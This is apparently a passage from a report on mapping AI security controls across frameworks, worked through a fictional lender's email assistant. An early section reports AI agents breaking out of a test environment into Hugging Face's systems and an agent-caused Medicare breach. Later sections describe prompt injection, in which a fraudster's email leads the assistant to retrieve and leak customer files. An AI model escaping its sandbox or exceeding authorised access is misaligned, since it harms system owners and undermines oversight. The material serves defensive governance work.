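"Protected against states" is therefore still ambiguous, because a state might treat the theft as routine or as a national priority. A laboratory at SL4 could expect to stop a routine operation but not one given national priority. RAND's levels are very narrow in scope, since they cover only the theft of model weights, but they measure the strength of protection, which the broader catalogues do not. The lender holds no weights, so these controls naturally fall to the model's supplier, but the lender could ask which level the supplier aims for and who has tested its security against that level.

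### When no outsider has attacked

If no outsider had taken control of OpenAI's agent, whether the Medicare breach was a security failure depends on how security is defined, which is disputed. On one view, it was not. Huang and colleagues use "security" for intentional attacks and "safety" for unintended failures, and argue that each needs a different kind of assessment. Their method considers three attackers: someone who tampers with suppliers' components, someone who sends requests to the model, and an insider with access to data. These categories were not meant to include an agent that causes harm by itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026) similarly treats escapes of AI models as industrial accidents.

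This distinction helps investigators. After an attack, they look for the intruder and close off the route used to get in, but after an unprompted failure they have to examine the agent's training, task and test environment. It also stops security teams from becoming responsible for every mistake a model makes.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) takes the opposing view, which starts from the harm. It argues that security standards should protect AI systems from both unintentional failures and attacks, and that standards for agents should cover whether an agent keeps to its task and within its limits. ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described an "end-to-end intrusion" lasting about two and a half days when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into its systems. Hugging Face's defenders had to respond much as they would to a human intruder,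 so victims have reason to agree with this view. Earlier editions of ISO/IEC 27000 also didn't require an attacker, defining a threat as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident".

OWASP's entry on Rogue Agents is ambiguous about whether it covers an agent that nobody has tampered with. Nguyen and colleagues summarise it as "rogue agent misalignment", which would include such an agent, while other summaries describe a compromised agent. Two companies using the same list could therefore disagree about whether it covers the Medicare breach.

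The broader view is better for choosing controls, provided it has a limit. A reasonable limit is to include only cases where the agent went beyond the access or actions its owner had authorised, or entered a system without permission from that system's owner. The Medicare breach qualifies. It would also qualify if the lender's assistant mistakenly emailed one customer's bank statements to another, because the lender authorised it to send customers only their own data. An inaccurate summary of a payslip would not qualify, although it could still lead to a bad loan.

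The lender should therefore add unprompted actions by the assistant to its own list of threats, since neither ATLAS nor ISO/IEC 27090 is likely to list them. Some of its existing controls already apply, such as the mail gateway, which blocks a message to an unapproved address whether a fraudster's letter or the model's own error caused it. A filter for malicious instructions would not stop a message caused by the model's own error, because there would be no such instructions to detect.

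## What it means to map one control to another

The lender wants to show that a control it already has, such as the mail gateway, also meets a requirement in CSA's matrix or ETSI's standard, rather than have a separate set of safeguards for every framework. This requires a mapping, or crosswalk, a record of which items in one document relate to items in another.

Many mappings are just two columns of identifiers. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) criticise such mappings in NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, because they don't show how the two items in a row are related. In their example, a mapping links a standard's Identity Governance control to AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53. The two controls could be equivalent, one could be part of the other or a prerequisite for it, or they could only overlap. A reader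 has to study both documents to find out. A company that has implemented one control has nothing left to do if the two are equivalent, but may still have most of the work to do if they only overlap.

### Three steps

Scarfone and colleagues propose that people who make mappings add three steps to their usual process:

1. State the use: who will rely on the mapping and why, which kinds of item it covers, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it is.
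2. Choose a relationship style, a fixed vocabulary for describing how two items relate.
3. Evaluate the pairs and record the relationship, with a reason for each.

The first step matters because a mapping made for one purpose can mislead people who use it for another. If the lender's engineers wanted further reading on email security, they could usefully link the gateway to every passage on the subject. An auditor would be wrong to treat those links as a list of requirements that the gateway meets.

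The mapper also has to choose a level of detail. Linking a control to a whole family in SP 800-53 is quick but gives little information, while working through every control and enhancement may take longer than the result is worth. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships and asking other experts to review a sample before mapping the rest.

### Four styles

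| Style | What it records | Example from NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | That two items are related, and nothing more | CSF outcome ID.RA-01, on identifying vulnerabilities, and SP 800-53 control CA-2, on assessing controls |
| Supportive | How one item can or does help achieve the other | A certificate authority, which issues digital identities, is one way to support PR.AA-01, on managing identities and credentials |
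| Set theory | How far the contents of two items coincide | CSF outcome PR.IR-03 has the same meaning as PR.PT-P4 in NIST's Privacy Framework |
| Structural | That one item belongs under another in a hierarchy | The CSF category DE.AE is the parent of the outcome DE.AE-07 |

Scarfone and colleagues criticise the concept crosswalk, a two-column list, but still consider it suitable for pointing to further information or for a first draft. Structural mappings are the most objective because they copy a document's own hierarchy. However, they don't show whether an organisation needs the lower-level item to achieve the higher-level one.

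In the supportive style, item A "supports" item B if an organisation can use A, alone or with other items, to achieve B "in whole or in part". The gateway therefore supports a requirement to protect customer data, even though the lender needs many other safeguards to meet it. The mapper can add one of three properties:

- Example of: A is one way to achieve B, but there are others. The gateway is an example of how to stop the assistant from emailing strangers, because the lender could instead remove the mail tool.
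- Integral to: A is a necessary part of B. Checking recipients is integral to the gateway rule.
- Precedes: A has to come first but is not part of B. Verifying customers' addresses precedes the gateway rule, because the gateway needs an accurate list.

The other supportive relationships are "is supported by", "identical" (the same words), "equivalent" (the same meaning in different words), "contrary" (some parts contradict each other) and "no relationship". The set-theory style has nothing like "contrary", so it could not record the conflict if one framework required the lender to keep the assistant's emails for five years and another required it to delete them after one year.

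Deleting the descriptions of the relationships from a detailed mapping turns it into a concept crosswalk, but the remaining pairs don't contain enough information to reconstruct those descriptions.

### Controls as sets

The set-theory style is best suited to checking whether the lender already meets a requirement. Barrett, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, instruct mappers to treat each item as a set of concepts and compare the two sets. For controls, each set would naturally contain the things the control requires.

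Suppose the lender's control, L, requires that the assistant email only approved addresses and that the gateway log every email it blocks. The table compares L with five possible external requirements, each called E.

| What E requires | Relation of L to E | In symbols | Does L meet E? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved addresses only; a log of blocked emails | Equal: both contain the same things | L = E | Yes |
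| Approved addresses only | Superset: L contains everything in E and more | L ⊃ E | Yes |
| Approved addresses only; a log of blocked emails; a monthly review of the list | Subset: E contains everything in L and more | L ⊂ E | In part |
| A log of blocked emails; a scan of incoming mail | Intersecting: they share something, but each has content the other lacks | L ∩ E ≠ ∅, and neither contains the other | In part |
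| Encryption of stored customer files | Unrelated: they share nothing | L ∩ E = ∅ | No |

The lender's control meets an external requirement only if it contains everything in that requirement, so the relation has to be "equal" or "superset". The direction of the relation therefore matters. In the third row, L is a subset of E. If someone swapped the columns without changing the labels, the row would show L as a superset of E, and the control would appear to exceed the requirement even though it lacks a monthly review.

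Barrett and colleagues also let mappers rate the strength of a relationship from 0 for unrelated items to 10 for equal ones, but they don't prescribe how to choose the number. The score also doesn't show which item covers more. If a requirement had ten parts and the lender met nine, a mapper could reasonably rate the pair 9, even though the lender would still have a gap.

An empty row is ambiguous too, because the mapper may have found no relationship or may never have looked. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Index*, which defines a machine-readable format for mappings, warns users not to infer anything from what a mapping leaves out.

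### Wording, meaning and function

A mapper also has to record the grounds for each judgement. Scarfone and colleagues allow three: syntactic (how similar the wording is), semantic (how similar the meaning is) and functional (how similar the results are when someone carries out both items).

The relation between two controls can depend on whether they are compared by wording, meaning or function. Version 1.1 of NIST's CSF has an outcome on credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes", and the matching outcome in its Privacy Framework covers "authorized individuals, processes, and devices". Their wording only intersects. Their meanings are equal if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people, but the first is a subset of the second if "individuals" is the broader term. Barrett and colleagues advise choosing the strictest basis that applies, with wording as the strictest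 and function as the loosest, because wording requires the least interpretation.

The relation between two controls can reverse depending on whether they are compared by wording or by function. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* compares the control "Implement TLS" with "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". TLS is the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, and its versions run from 1.0 to 1.3. NIST calls the first control a subset of the second by wording, because the second adds a requirement about versions. It calls the first control a superset by function, because the first permits all four versions and the second permits only two.

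Both answers are correct, but they count different things. Let R(X) be the set of things that control X requires, and P(X) the set of implementations it permits. Adding requirements can only rule out implementations, so:

if R(A) ⊇ R(B), then P(A) ⊆ P(B)

The lender therefore meets an external requirement if its own control is a superset when the sets contain requirements, or a subset when they contain permitted implementations. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a study that combines AI governance frameworks for transport systems, uses sets of implementations. It defines one obligation as stricter than another when the implementations that satisfy it are a proper subset of those that satisfy the other. If the lender copied "subset" from such a mapping into its own table, where the sets contain requirements, it would record a gap that did not exist.

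### Chaining through a third framework

Nobody has mapped every framework to every other, so organisations often link two frameworks through a third document that is mapped to both. NIST's online catalogue of mappings includes a tool for doing this. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) gives an example that starts from SP 800-171, a set of requirements for protecting sensitive government information outside federal systems. Requirement 3.4.1 maps to control CM-8 in SP 800-53, and CM-8 maps to four CSF outcomes, so an analyst can begin by comparing 3.4.1 with those four. NIST treats the results as non-authoritative and warns that implementing one item does not necessarily mean complying with the other.

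Set theory shows what does follow from such a chain. *Algebras of ontology alignment relations* (Euzenat, 2008) works out the rules for ontologies, the structured vocabularies that software uses to describe a subject. In its example, the German term *Stadtgebiet* (urban area) is more general than the French *ville* (town), and *ville* overlaps with the English "municipality". So *Stadtgebiet* either contains "municipality" or overlaps with it, but the two links aren't enough to tell which.

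The table applies Euzenat's rules to three controls, A, B and C. Each cell lists every relation A could have to C, given A's relation to B and B's relation to C. The table leaves out "equal" because if one of those two relations is "equal", A's relation to C is the same as the other.

| | B is a superset of C | B is a subset of C | B intersects C | B is unrelated to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A is a superset of B** | Superset | Anything except unrelated | Superset or intersecting | Superset, intersecting or unrelated |
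| **A is a subset of B** | Anything | Subset | Subset, intersecting or unrelated | Unrelated |
| **A intersects B** | Superset, intersecting or unrelated | Subset or intersecting | Anything | Superset, intersecting or unrelated |
| **A is unrelated to B** | Unrelated | Subset, intersecting or unrelated | Subset, intersecting or unrelated | Anything |

When both links in a chain show containment in the same direction, the first item and the last have the same relationship. For example, if the lender's control contains everything in the middle item, which in turn contains everything in the external requirement, the lender meets the requirement. Apart from chains with an "equal" link, this is the only combination in the table that guarantees the requirement is met.

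If one control intersects a second, and the second intersects a third, nothing follows about how the first relates to the third. The lender's control L, for example, requires approved addresses and a log of blocked emails. Suppose the middle framework requires the same log and a scan of incoming mail for hidden instructions, so it intersects L. The external framework requires that scan and a new test of the filter whenever the model changes, so it intersects the middle one. L and the external requirement have nothing in common, and a lender that relied on this chain of mappings would claim to filter incoming mail when it only restricts outgoing mail. But if the external framework had instead required exactly what L does, it would also have intersected the middle requirement, and the lender would have met it in full.

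A broad middle document causes a similar problem. The lender's rule that loan officers may open only their own customers' files is a subset of AC-06, Least Privilege, and so is a requirement to limit an agent's tools. The table therefore allows any relation between the two. Here they are unrelated, although a concept crosswalk through SP 800-53 would list them side by side.

The table also depends on conditions that real mappings may not meet. Inants and Euzenat point out in *An Algebra of Qualitative Taxonomical Relations for Ontology Alignments* that these rules are sound only if no set is empty. For example, two controls that each contain a third must normally overlap, but they may have nothing in common if the third has been withdrawn by its publisher and now requires nothing.

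Both links must also use the same basis for comparison. Suppose the lender and the external framework both require TLS 1.3 or above, while the middle framework requires 1.2 or above. The first mapper compares permitted versions and calls the lender's rule a subset of the middle one. The second compares requirements and calls the middle rule a subset of the external one. Chaining these mappings makes the lender's rule a proper subset of the external rule, which is impossible because those rules are identical.

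This helps explain why NIST's warning covers even "equal" links. In set theory, if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But two mappers may have used different grounds for their links, or understood B differently. Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about "supports", since the way A supports B may differ from the way B supports C.

### A threat and a control

OWASP's entry on Prompt Injection has no set of requirements to compare with the gateway's. The gateway limits the damage an injection can do, so calling the entry and the gateway "unrelated" would be misleading. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their styles cannot map the parts of a technology to threats and countermeasures, and they allow for custom styles.

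The relation needed here is "mitigates". The *Methodology Overview* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes how the centre maps security controls to the attack techniques in ATT&CK. For cloud products, the centre records whether a control protects against a technique, detects it or responds to it, and rates the effect as minimal, partial or significant. On this scale, the lender's gateway would give significant protection against a stranger who wants files sent to an outside address, but minimal protection against a dishonest customer with an approved address. Whoever does the mapping therefore has to specify the attacker as well as the technique.

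Such mappings help a company find attacks that its controls do not address. In January, MITRE (2026) released one, made with CSA and companies including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, that links CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix to ATT&CK. But two controls cannot be mapped to each other just because they mitigate the same attack. An email filter and the gateway both mitigate prompt injection, but a lender with only the gateway does not meet a requirement to filter its email.

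ATT&CK's mitigations describe things to do, which makes them easier to compare with legal requirements. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations* (2025) makes this comparison for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The researchers matched each mitigation with only one requirement, the "most representative and illuminating", and settled disagreements by negotiation. This keeps the result simple, but a mitigation that helps with two requirements appears under only one.

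### An outcome and a procedure

Suppose the lender wants to map a procedure to the CSF outcome PR.AA-01, on identities and credentials. Under the procedure, an administrator replaces the password of the assistant's service account on the first Monday of each month. The outcome also covers staff and laptops but does not specify when to replace passwords, so in set terms the two intersect at most, which is accurate but not very informative.

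The supportive style describes the pair better because the procedure supports the outcome and is an example of how to achieve part of it. The lender could achieve that part another way, perhaps with credentials that expire after an hour.

The label "example of" also means that following the procedure does not prove the outcome. The administrator could change the password every month and then paste the new one into a document that all staff can read. The lender would have followed its procedure but managed the credential badly. To check the outcome, an assessor would have to find out who can actually use the account.

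### The same words for a database and an agent

A control for a database and a control for an AI agent may have the same wording, such as "give each program only the access it needs for its task".

Suppose a reporting program reads the same three database tables every night. The lender gives it access to those tables only, and a tester confirms that it cannot open any others. The program's code is fixed, so nothing written in the tables can make it do anything else.

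The assistant needs access to every customer's file to do its whole job, since any customer might email, but it needs only one file to answer a single email. If "task" means the whole job, the lender can grant access to every file and truthfully report that the assistant has only what it needs. A fraudster's email could then make the assistant retrieve any file. If "task" means a single email, the lender has to change the assistant's permissions with every message, which is much harder to build and test.

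The two controls therefore have the same wording, may or may not have the same meaning, and produce very different results. Someone who compared only the requirements would miss this even for AC-06, because NIST puts its AI additions in the control's discussion. The mistake could be serious because, according to NIST, an accurate mapping lets assessors reuse results and evidence from one framework when they assess a system against another. Here they would be using a successful database test as evidence about the assistant.

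Dhiman argues more broadly that most mappings compare controls but neglect differences in legal status, in whom or what the rules govern, and in what counts as a risk, so a mapping can fail "silently". For example, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act both require risk assessments, but certification to the standard covers an organisation's processes, while the Act's security duties apply to a particular system.

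### Does prose have exact contents?

All of this assumes that someone can list what a control requires. A critic could object that ordinary prose does not define an exact set of requirements. One reader might take "limit agents to the tools they need" to mean listing the tools and removing those the agent does not need. Another might add a regular review and a named owner, because without them the limit would not last. The first reader could then call the lender's control a superset and the second could call it a subset, and neither could prove the other wrong from the text. On this view, the symbols make a reader's opinion look more exact than it is.

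Scarfone and colleagues concede part of this. They say that machines can apply software settings without ambiguity, but that people have to interpret prose both when they make a mapping and when they use it.

Mappers can reduce the problem by writing out what each control contains before comparing controls. Barrett and colleagues advise splitting any item with more than one main topic, and NIST recommends mapping individual statements instead of whole controls where possible. *UGAF-ITS* breaks its sources into "atomic obligations" and labels them from fixed lists. *Atomic Security Concerns* (2026) explores the hypothesis that a finite set of irreducible concerns could make up every security concept. If it proves true, all mappers could build their sets from the same elements, but people would still have to decide which concerns a given sentence contains.

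A claim that one control contains another can be tested without a complete list of what each requires. If control A contains everything in requirement B, no system can satisfy A and fail B, so finding one system that does disproves the claim. Suppose someone maps CSA's IAM-18, on agents' tools, as a superset of a rule that agents may write only to approved addresses. With the gateway switched off, the lender's assistant could satisfy IAM-18 and still email a stranger, so the claim is false however one divides up the wording of IAM-18.

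The test cannot prove a containment claim, because there may be a counterexample nobody has thought of. It also doesn't settle what "need" means. The objection is therefore right that a set relation holds only under a particular reading of the two texts, so the lender has good reason to record that reading beside each "superset". An assessor who disagrees can then dispute a specific requirement instead of the whole mapping.

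## How an organisation aligns its own controls

Mapping is one part of aligning an organisation's controls with a framework. The lender first has to inventory its AI systems and choose a framework to compare them with. It then splits the framework's requirements into single statements, maps each one to the lender's controls, records the gaps, gives each gap an owner and attaches evidence. When something changes, it repeats the affected steps. Dhiman condenses a similar procedure into four steps. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) schedules the inventory for the first week of a 30-day assessment and the comparison of controls for the second.

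### The inventory

The inventory needs an entry for every AI model and agent. The Secure Controls Framework, a free catalogue of 1,534 controls, includes *AI Model & Agent Inventory & Lifecycle Management*, which calls for tracking the owner, purpose and status of each model and agent from development to decommissioning. The lender also needs to know the supplier, the model version, the data the system can read and the tools it can use.

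CoSAI also classifies agents by level of autonomy, from L0 (the system only provides information) to L5 (it makes decisions across several fields and people review them afterwards). At L3, people actively monitor the agent, while at L4 they only handle exceptions. The lender's staff look only at the emails its gateway holds back, so the assistant is at L4. CoSAI recommends reviewing this classification every quarter for agents at L3 or above.

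Dhiman recommends recording a system's legal category separately from the organisation's own risk assessment. Otherwise, a team that assessed a system as low-risk might overlook that the law treats it as high-risk.

An inventory based only on purchase records would miss the tools that employees chose themselves. CoSAI suggests checking departments' subscriptions and network traffic to AI services. Suppose the lender does this and finds two loan officers pasting payslips into a public chatbot. The chatbot goes into the inventory even though nobody approved it. In CSA's terms, the lender is both an Application Provider and an AI Customer for the assistant, but only an AI Customer for the chatbot.

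### Choosing an anchor

An anchor is the framework that the organisation compares in full with its controls before it looks at any others. The lender chooses CSA's AI Controls Matrix because the matrix separates the lender's duties from its supplier's and comes with guidelines for auditors. According to *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), companies can also use the matrix's questionnaire to evaluate vendors, and CSA has mapped the matrix to documents including ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. CSA also planned "reverse mappings", which show where the matrix falls short of another standard.

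Another organisation could reasonably choose differently. If its customers wanted a certificate, ISO/IEC 42001 would be a better anchor, and a bank whose examiners used the CRI framework would probably start with that. The lender should write down the reason for its choice, because it will need to reconsider if that reason no longer applies.

The matrix's weakness is its vague wording, so the lender borrows more specific requirements from other catalogues where it needs them.

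### Splitting requirements

Some catalogue entries contain several requirements. The Secure Controls Framework's *Trustworthy AI & Autonomous Technologies* covers eight qualities in one sentence, including safety, fairness and security. Splitting it gives eight statements, but nobody can test "the assistant is secure" until the lender makes it more specific. The framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Risk Mapping* is easier to split. It combines finding the AI in use with mapping it to legal risks, and a company could do one without the other.

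The lender's results depend on how finely it splits requirements. In a draft chapter of OWASP's AISVS, *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, one requirement sets five limits on each task: how deeply an agent may call itself, how much it may run in parallel, how long it may take, how many tokens it may use and how much it may spend. A company with only a spending cap would record one partly met requirement if it kept the entry whole, but one met and four unmet if it split the entry into five. The lender should therefore split the requirements before it looks at its own controls, so that it can't choose the split that makes them look best.

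### Twelve requirements

The table shows the lender's first attempt to map its controls to 12 requirements from its anchor and other catalogues. The requirements paraphrase real documents, but the lender's controls and results are invented. Each relation is read from the lender's control to the external requirement and compares what the two require.

| No. | Requirement | Source | What the lender has | Relation | Result |
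|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set security boundaries for agents | AI Controls Matrix v1.1, AIS-11 | The mail gateway | Superset | Met |
| 2 | Replace agents' credentials on a set schedule | OWASP, AISVS v1.0-C9.4.3 | A new password every month | Superset | Met |
| 3 | Investigate outside providers | ETSI EN 304 223 | A yearly supplier review, which now includes the model supplier | Superset | Met |
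| 4 | Limit the assistant's permissions on other systems to what it needs | ETSI EN 304 223, 5.1.2-6 | The gateway limits recipients, but the service account can open every customer's file | Intersecting | Partly met |
| 5 | Validate, filter or block input as necessary | AI Controls Matrix v1.1, AIS-09 | A scanner finds malware in incoming mail but not hidden instructions | Subset | Partly met |
| 6 | Check for vulnerabilities after significant changes to the model | NIST's overlay outline, RA-05 | Tests before the lender's own releases, but not after the supplier's updates | Intersecting | Partly met |
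| 7 | Record an owner for every AI model and agent | Secure Controls Framework, AAT-01.4 | An owner for the assistant but not for the public chatbot | Subset | Partly met |
| 8 | Record who owns the control for each objective | AI Controls Matrix v1.1, STA-05 | Owners for the lender's own controls but not for the supplier's | Subset | Partly met |
| 9 | Base an agent's access to information on the user's credentials | AI Controls Matrix v1.1, guidelines for IAM-16 | Nothing; all loan officers' questions go through one service account | None found | Unmet |
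| 10 | Enforce a spending limit for each task | *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, draft 9.1.1 | Nothing | None found | Unmet |
| 11 | Require a checkpoint before irreversible actions | *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, draft C9.2 | Nothing; replies to approved addresses go out at once | None found | Unmet |
| 12 | Map the AI in use to legal risks | Secure Controls Framework, AAT-02.1 | An empty field in the inventory | None found | Unmet |

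The lender writes "none found" instead of leaving a cell blank, so readers know someone looked. In requirement 11, it takes "checkpoint" to mean approval by a person, because the heading of that part of the draft mentions approval. An assessor who thought an automatic check was enough might judge that the gateway partly meets the requirement.

Coverage depends on the counting rule:

- If any link counts, the lender covers 8 of 12 requirements, or 67%.
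- If only full satisfaction counts, it covers 3 of 12, or 25%.
- If a partly met requirement counts as half, it covers 5.5 of 12, or 46%.

A manager who reads only "67% coverage" could think that two thirds of the work is finished, although five of those eight requirements still have gaps. The lender should state the rule beside the figure. The percentages also describe only the 12 selected requirements, so they don't show how well the lender conforms to any of the catalogues.

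Even the three requirements that the lender meets differ in value. It meets number 1 partly because the wording is so loose that almost any working boundary would satisfy it. Number 3 requires the lender to investigate its supplier, but the lender could find serious problems and still meet the requirement.

### Weighing the gaps by risk

A partly met requirement can leave more risk than an unmet one, so the lender ranks the gaps by risk instead of automatically starting with the four unmet requirements. For each gap, it multiplies likelihood by harm, each scored from 1 to 3, to get a weight. It then multiplies the weight by the share of the work still missing, which it sets at 1 for unmet requirements and 0.5 for partly met ones. All the figures below are invented.

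| Gap | Likelihood × harm | Share missing | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Access based on the user's credentials | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4. Permissions on other systems | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 11. Checkpoint before irreversible actions | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Input filtering | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 12. Legal risks | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Checks after model changes | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
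| 10. Spending limit | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7. Owners for all AI systems | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8. Owners for all controls | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The assistant's permissions now come second, ahead of three requirements that the lender doesn't meet at all, and the spending limit drops to joint sixth.

Weighting also shows that coverage is a poor target, because it gives managers an incentive to choose easy fixes over ones that reduce more risk. The lender could close gaps 7, 8 and 10 in a few days, mostly with paperwork and a setting. This would double its full coverage from 25% to 50% but reduce the remaining risk by only 15%, from 26.5 to 22.5. Closing gaps 9 and 4 would be much harder, because engineers would have to rebuild how the assistant opens files. That would raise full coverage only to 42% but reduce the remaining risk by 40%.

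The scores are judgements, and the 0.5 is especially rough. Because the gateway doesn't stop a dishonest customer, the lender might decide that more than two thirds of the risk under number 4 remains, which would move that gap to first place. The order is useful for starting a discussion about priorities, but the lender shouldn't treat a difference of one or two points as meaningful.

The lender also doesn't have to close every gap. Having loan officers approve each email would use up much of the time the assistant saves, so the lender might accept gap 11. In that case, a manager with the authority to accept the risk should sign the decision and set a date to review it. The requirement still counts as unmet.

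### Owners and evidence

Each gap needs an owner who can close it. For number 4, the owner is whoever can change the service account's permissions, not the compliance officer who found the problem. Dhiman recommends a single register that links every control to the requirements it serves and the evidence for it. The lender's entry for number 4 could look like this, again with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
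|---|---|
| Requirement | ETSI EN 304 223, version 2.1.1, provision 5.1.2-6: limit permissions to what the system needs |
| Reading | "Needs" means what the assistant needs for one email, not for its whole job |
| Internal control | Mail gateway rule, version 3 |
| Relation and reason | Intersecting, by meaning: the rule limits recipients but not files, and also logs blocked emails, which the provision does not require |
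| Gap | The service account can open every customer's file |
| Owner and deadline | Head of customer systems, 31 March 2027 |
| Evidence | Gateway configuration; report of a test on 2 December 2026 |
| Review after | A new tool, a new model version or a new edition of the standard |

One piece of evidence can serve several requirements. In Dhiman's example of a credit-scoring system, the same model documentation, test results and decision logs support a certificate, internal oversight and compliance with the law. An organisation still needs a separate reason for linking the evidence to each requirement. The lender's gateway test supports number 1 and part of number 4, but is irrelevant to number 9 because it doesn't show which files a loan officer can access.

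CoSAI expects more evidence as agents become more autonomous. At L2 and L3, organisations should test every quarter that a person can override the agent. At L4 and L5, they should test the off switch monthly or after each deployment, and keep complete logs of the agent's actions. The lender's single gateway test would not meet this standard.

### Adopt, map or share

The lender keeps its own control set and maps it to external frameworks. It could instead have adopted an external framework as its own control set, or used a common set that someone else had already mapped to many frameworks.

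Adopting a framework outright works best for a young company with few controls and one important customer. The 30-person firm that makes the lender's search index could use ETSI EN 304 223 as its internal rules. It would have no mapping to maintain, and the lender's assessor would recognise every entry. This becomes harder if a second customer asks for a different framework, or if the publisher renumbers its entries and the firm has to change its own policies to match. An established company would also have to replace controls that already have owners and tests.

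An internal set with outward mappings suits organisations like the lender, which has years of experience with its ISO/IEC 27001 controls. It can add a rule that fits its own business, such as the list of approved addresses, without waiting for a publisher to include one. It also needs only six mappings to cover six frameworks, whereas comparing every framework with every other would take 15. But it has to maintain all six itself, and the people who own the controls may be tempted to map an old control to a new requirement that it doesn't meet. For example, they could list "role-based access" beside number 9 in the table, even though it doesn't protect the search index.

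A ready-made common set makes the most sense for a large organisation that answers to many authorities. Three examples work quite differently.

The Secure Controls Framework is a full catalogue of controls that companies can adopt. According to its *SCF 2026.2 Newsletter* (2026), the framework now has published set-theory mappings for all but two of its source documents. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), for example, maps GOVERN 1.0 from NIST's AI RMF as a subset of control AAT-01 but as only intersecting with GOV-02. A company that had adopted AAT-01 could start from that link. The lender would first have to map its own controls to the catalogue and then chain the two mappings, which often leaves the final relation uncertain. The catalogue also has 1,534 controls, far more than the lender needs.

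The CRI Profile, CRI's general cybersecurity framework, consolidates more than 2,500 regulatory provisions into roughly 300 "diagnostic statements", according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense for the Financial Sector* (2025). A bank can answer one statement instead of several similar questions from different supervisors. However, a broad statement can hide differences between the provisions it covers, so the bank still has to read the original wording where a supervisor is strict. For AI, the bank would also need CRI's separate AI framework.

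OpenCRE is an online catalogue of common requirements, each linked to relevant sections of many standards. It is the quickest of the three for an engineer who wants to read everything on one subject. But its links show only that items are related, so the lender couldn't use OpenCRE alone to calculate coverage. Its AI content is also at an early stage. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) announced a beta version of a shared AI security taxonomy on OpenCRE, and a group in which OWASP, NIST, CSA, CoSAI and others coordinate their guidance.

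The internal set is the best choice for the lender because the lender already has working controls and only a few frameworks matter to it. The ready-made mappings can serve as first drafts. If the lender expanded into ten countries, a common set would probably save more work than it created.

### Dividing duties with the model supplier

Gaps 6 and 8 depend on the lender's model supplier. Cloud companies have long published tables that divide security duties between provider and customer, but CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* argues that this two-way split doesn't suit AI systems, which can combine models, platforms and agents from several companies. CoSAI's Shared Responsibility Framework, published in May 2026, instead has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central principle is that each activity has exactly one accountable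 party, but it doesn't specify which controls that party needs.

The principle works only if the activities are small enough. Nobody can be solely accountable for "preventing prompt injection", so in its example of a chatbot that leaks personal data, CoSAI divides that responsibility into smaller duties. The table applies them to the lender.

| Duty | Accountable party | In the lender's case | What the lender can check |
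|---|---|---|---|
| Address the model's susceptibility to injection and document its known weaknesses | Model provider | The supplier | The documents, and the model's behaviour in tests |
| Keep customers' systems isolated from each other | Cloud or platform provider | The supplier or its cloud company | An outside auditor's report |
| Build guardrails, input validation and limits on data access | Application developer | The lender's engineers | Everything |
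| Classify the data, decide what the assistant may reach, and plan for incidents | Deploying organisation | The lender's managers | Everything |

If a fraudster's email made the assistant leak a file, the lender could ask which of these four duties was neglected, instead of arguing with the supplier over blame for the whole incident. Two of the duties are the lender's. CoSAI's framework also covers different ways of buying AI. The lender's arrangement is closest to what it calls AI-PaaS, where the customer builds an application on a managed platform, designs the application's safety systems, and evaluates the model before choosing it.

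CoSAI doesn't apply its principle consistently. For AI-PaaS, it lists accountability for retrieved documents as "shared". At L4 and L5, it says the agent platform's provider and the application developer share accountability. For companies that run everything on rented infrastructure, its overview table marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The retrieved documents matter most to the lender because they include customers' files. The lender should take on accountability for them itself, since it chooses what goes into the index and the supplier sees only the passages the assistant sends.

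The framework also doesn't divide duties between any particular supplier and its customers. CoSAI planned mappings that would do this, and *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) provides one for Anthropic because none existed yet. It may help Anthropic's customers prepare for negotiations, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. CoSAI leaves penalties and remedies to laws and contracts, so the lender should write the division of duties into its contract with the supplier. The lender's own customers will still hold it responsible. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

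### Controls the lender cannot inspect

The lender can't visit the supplier's data centre or watch it train a model, but it can ask for evidence. From model providers, CoSAI expects documentation of the model and its training data, bias evaluations, simulated attack results and a list of software components. From platform providers, it expects a summary of penetration tests, commitments on handling incidents and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls over a period of time. The lender should check that the report is recent and covers the service it buys, because a report on another system, such as the supplier's office network, can look much the same.

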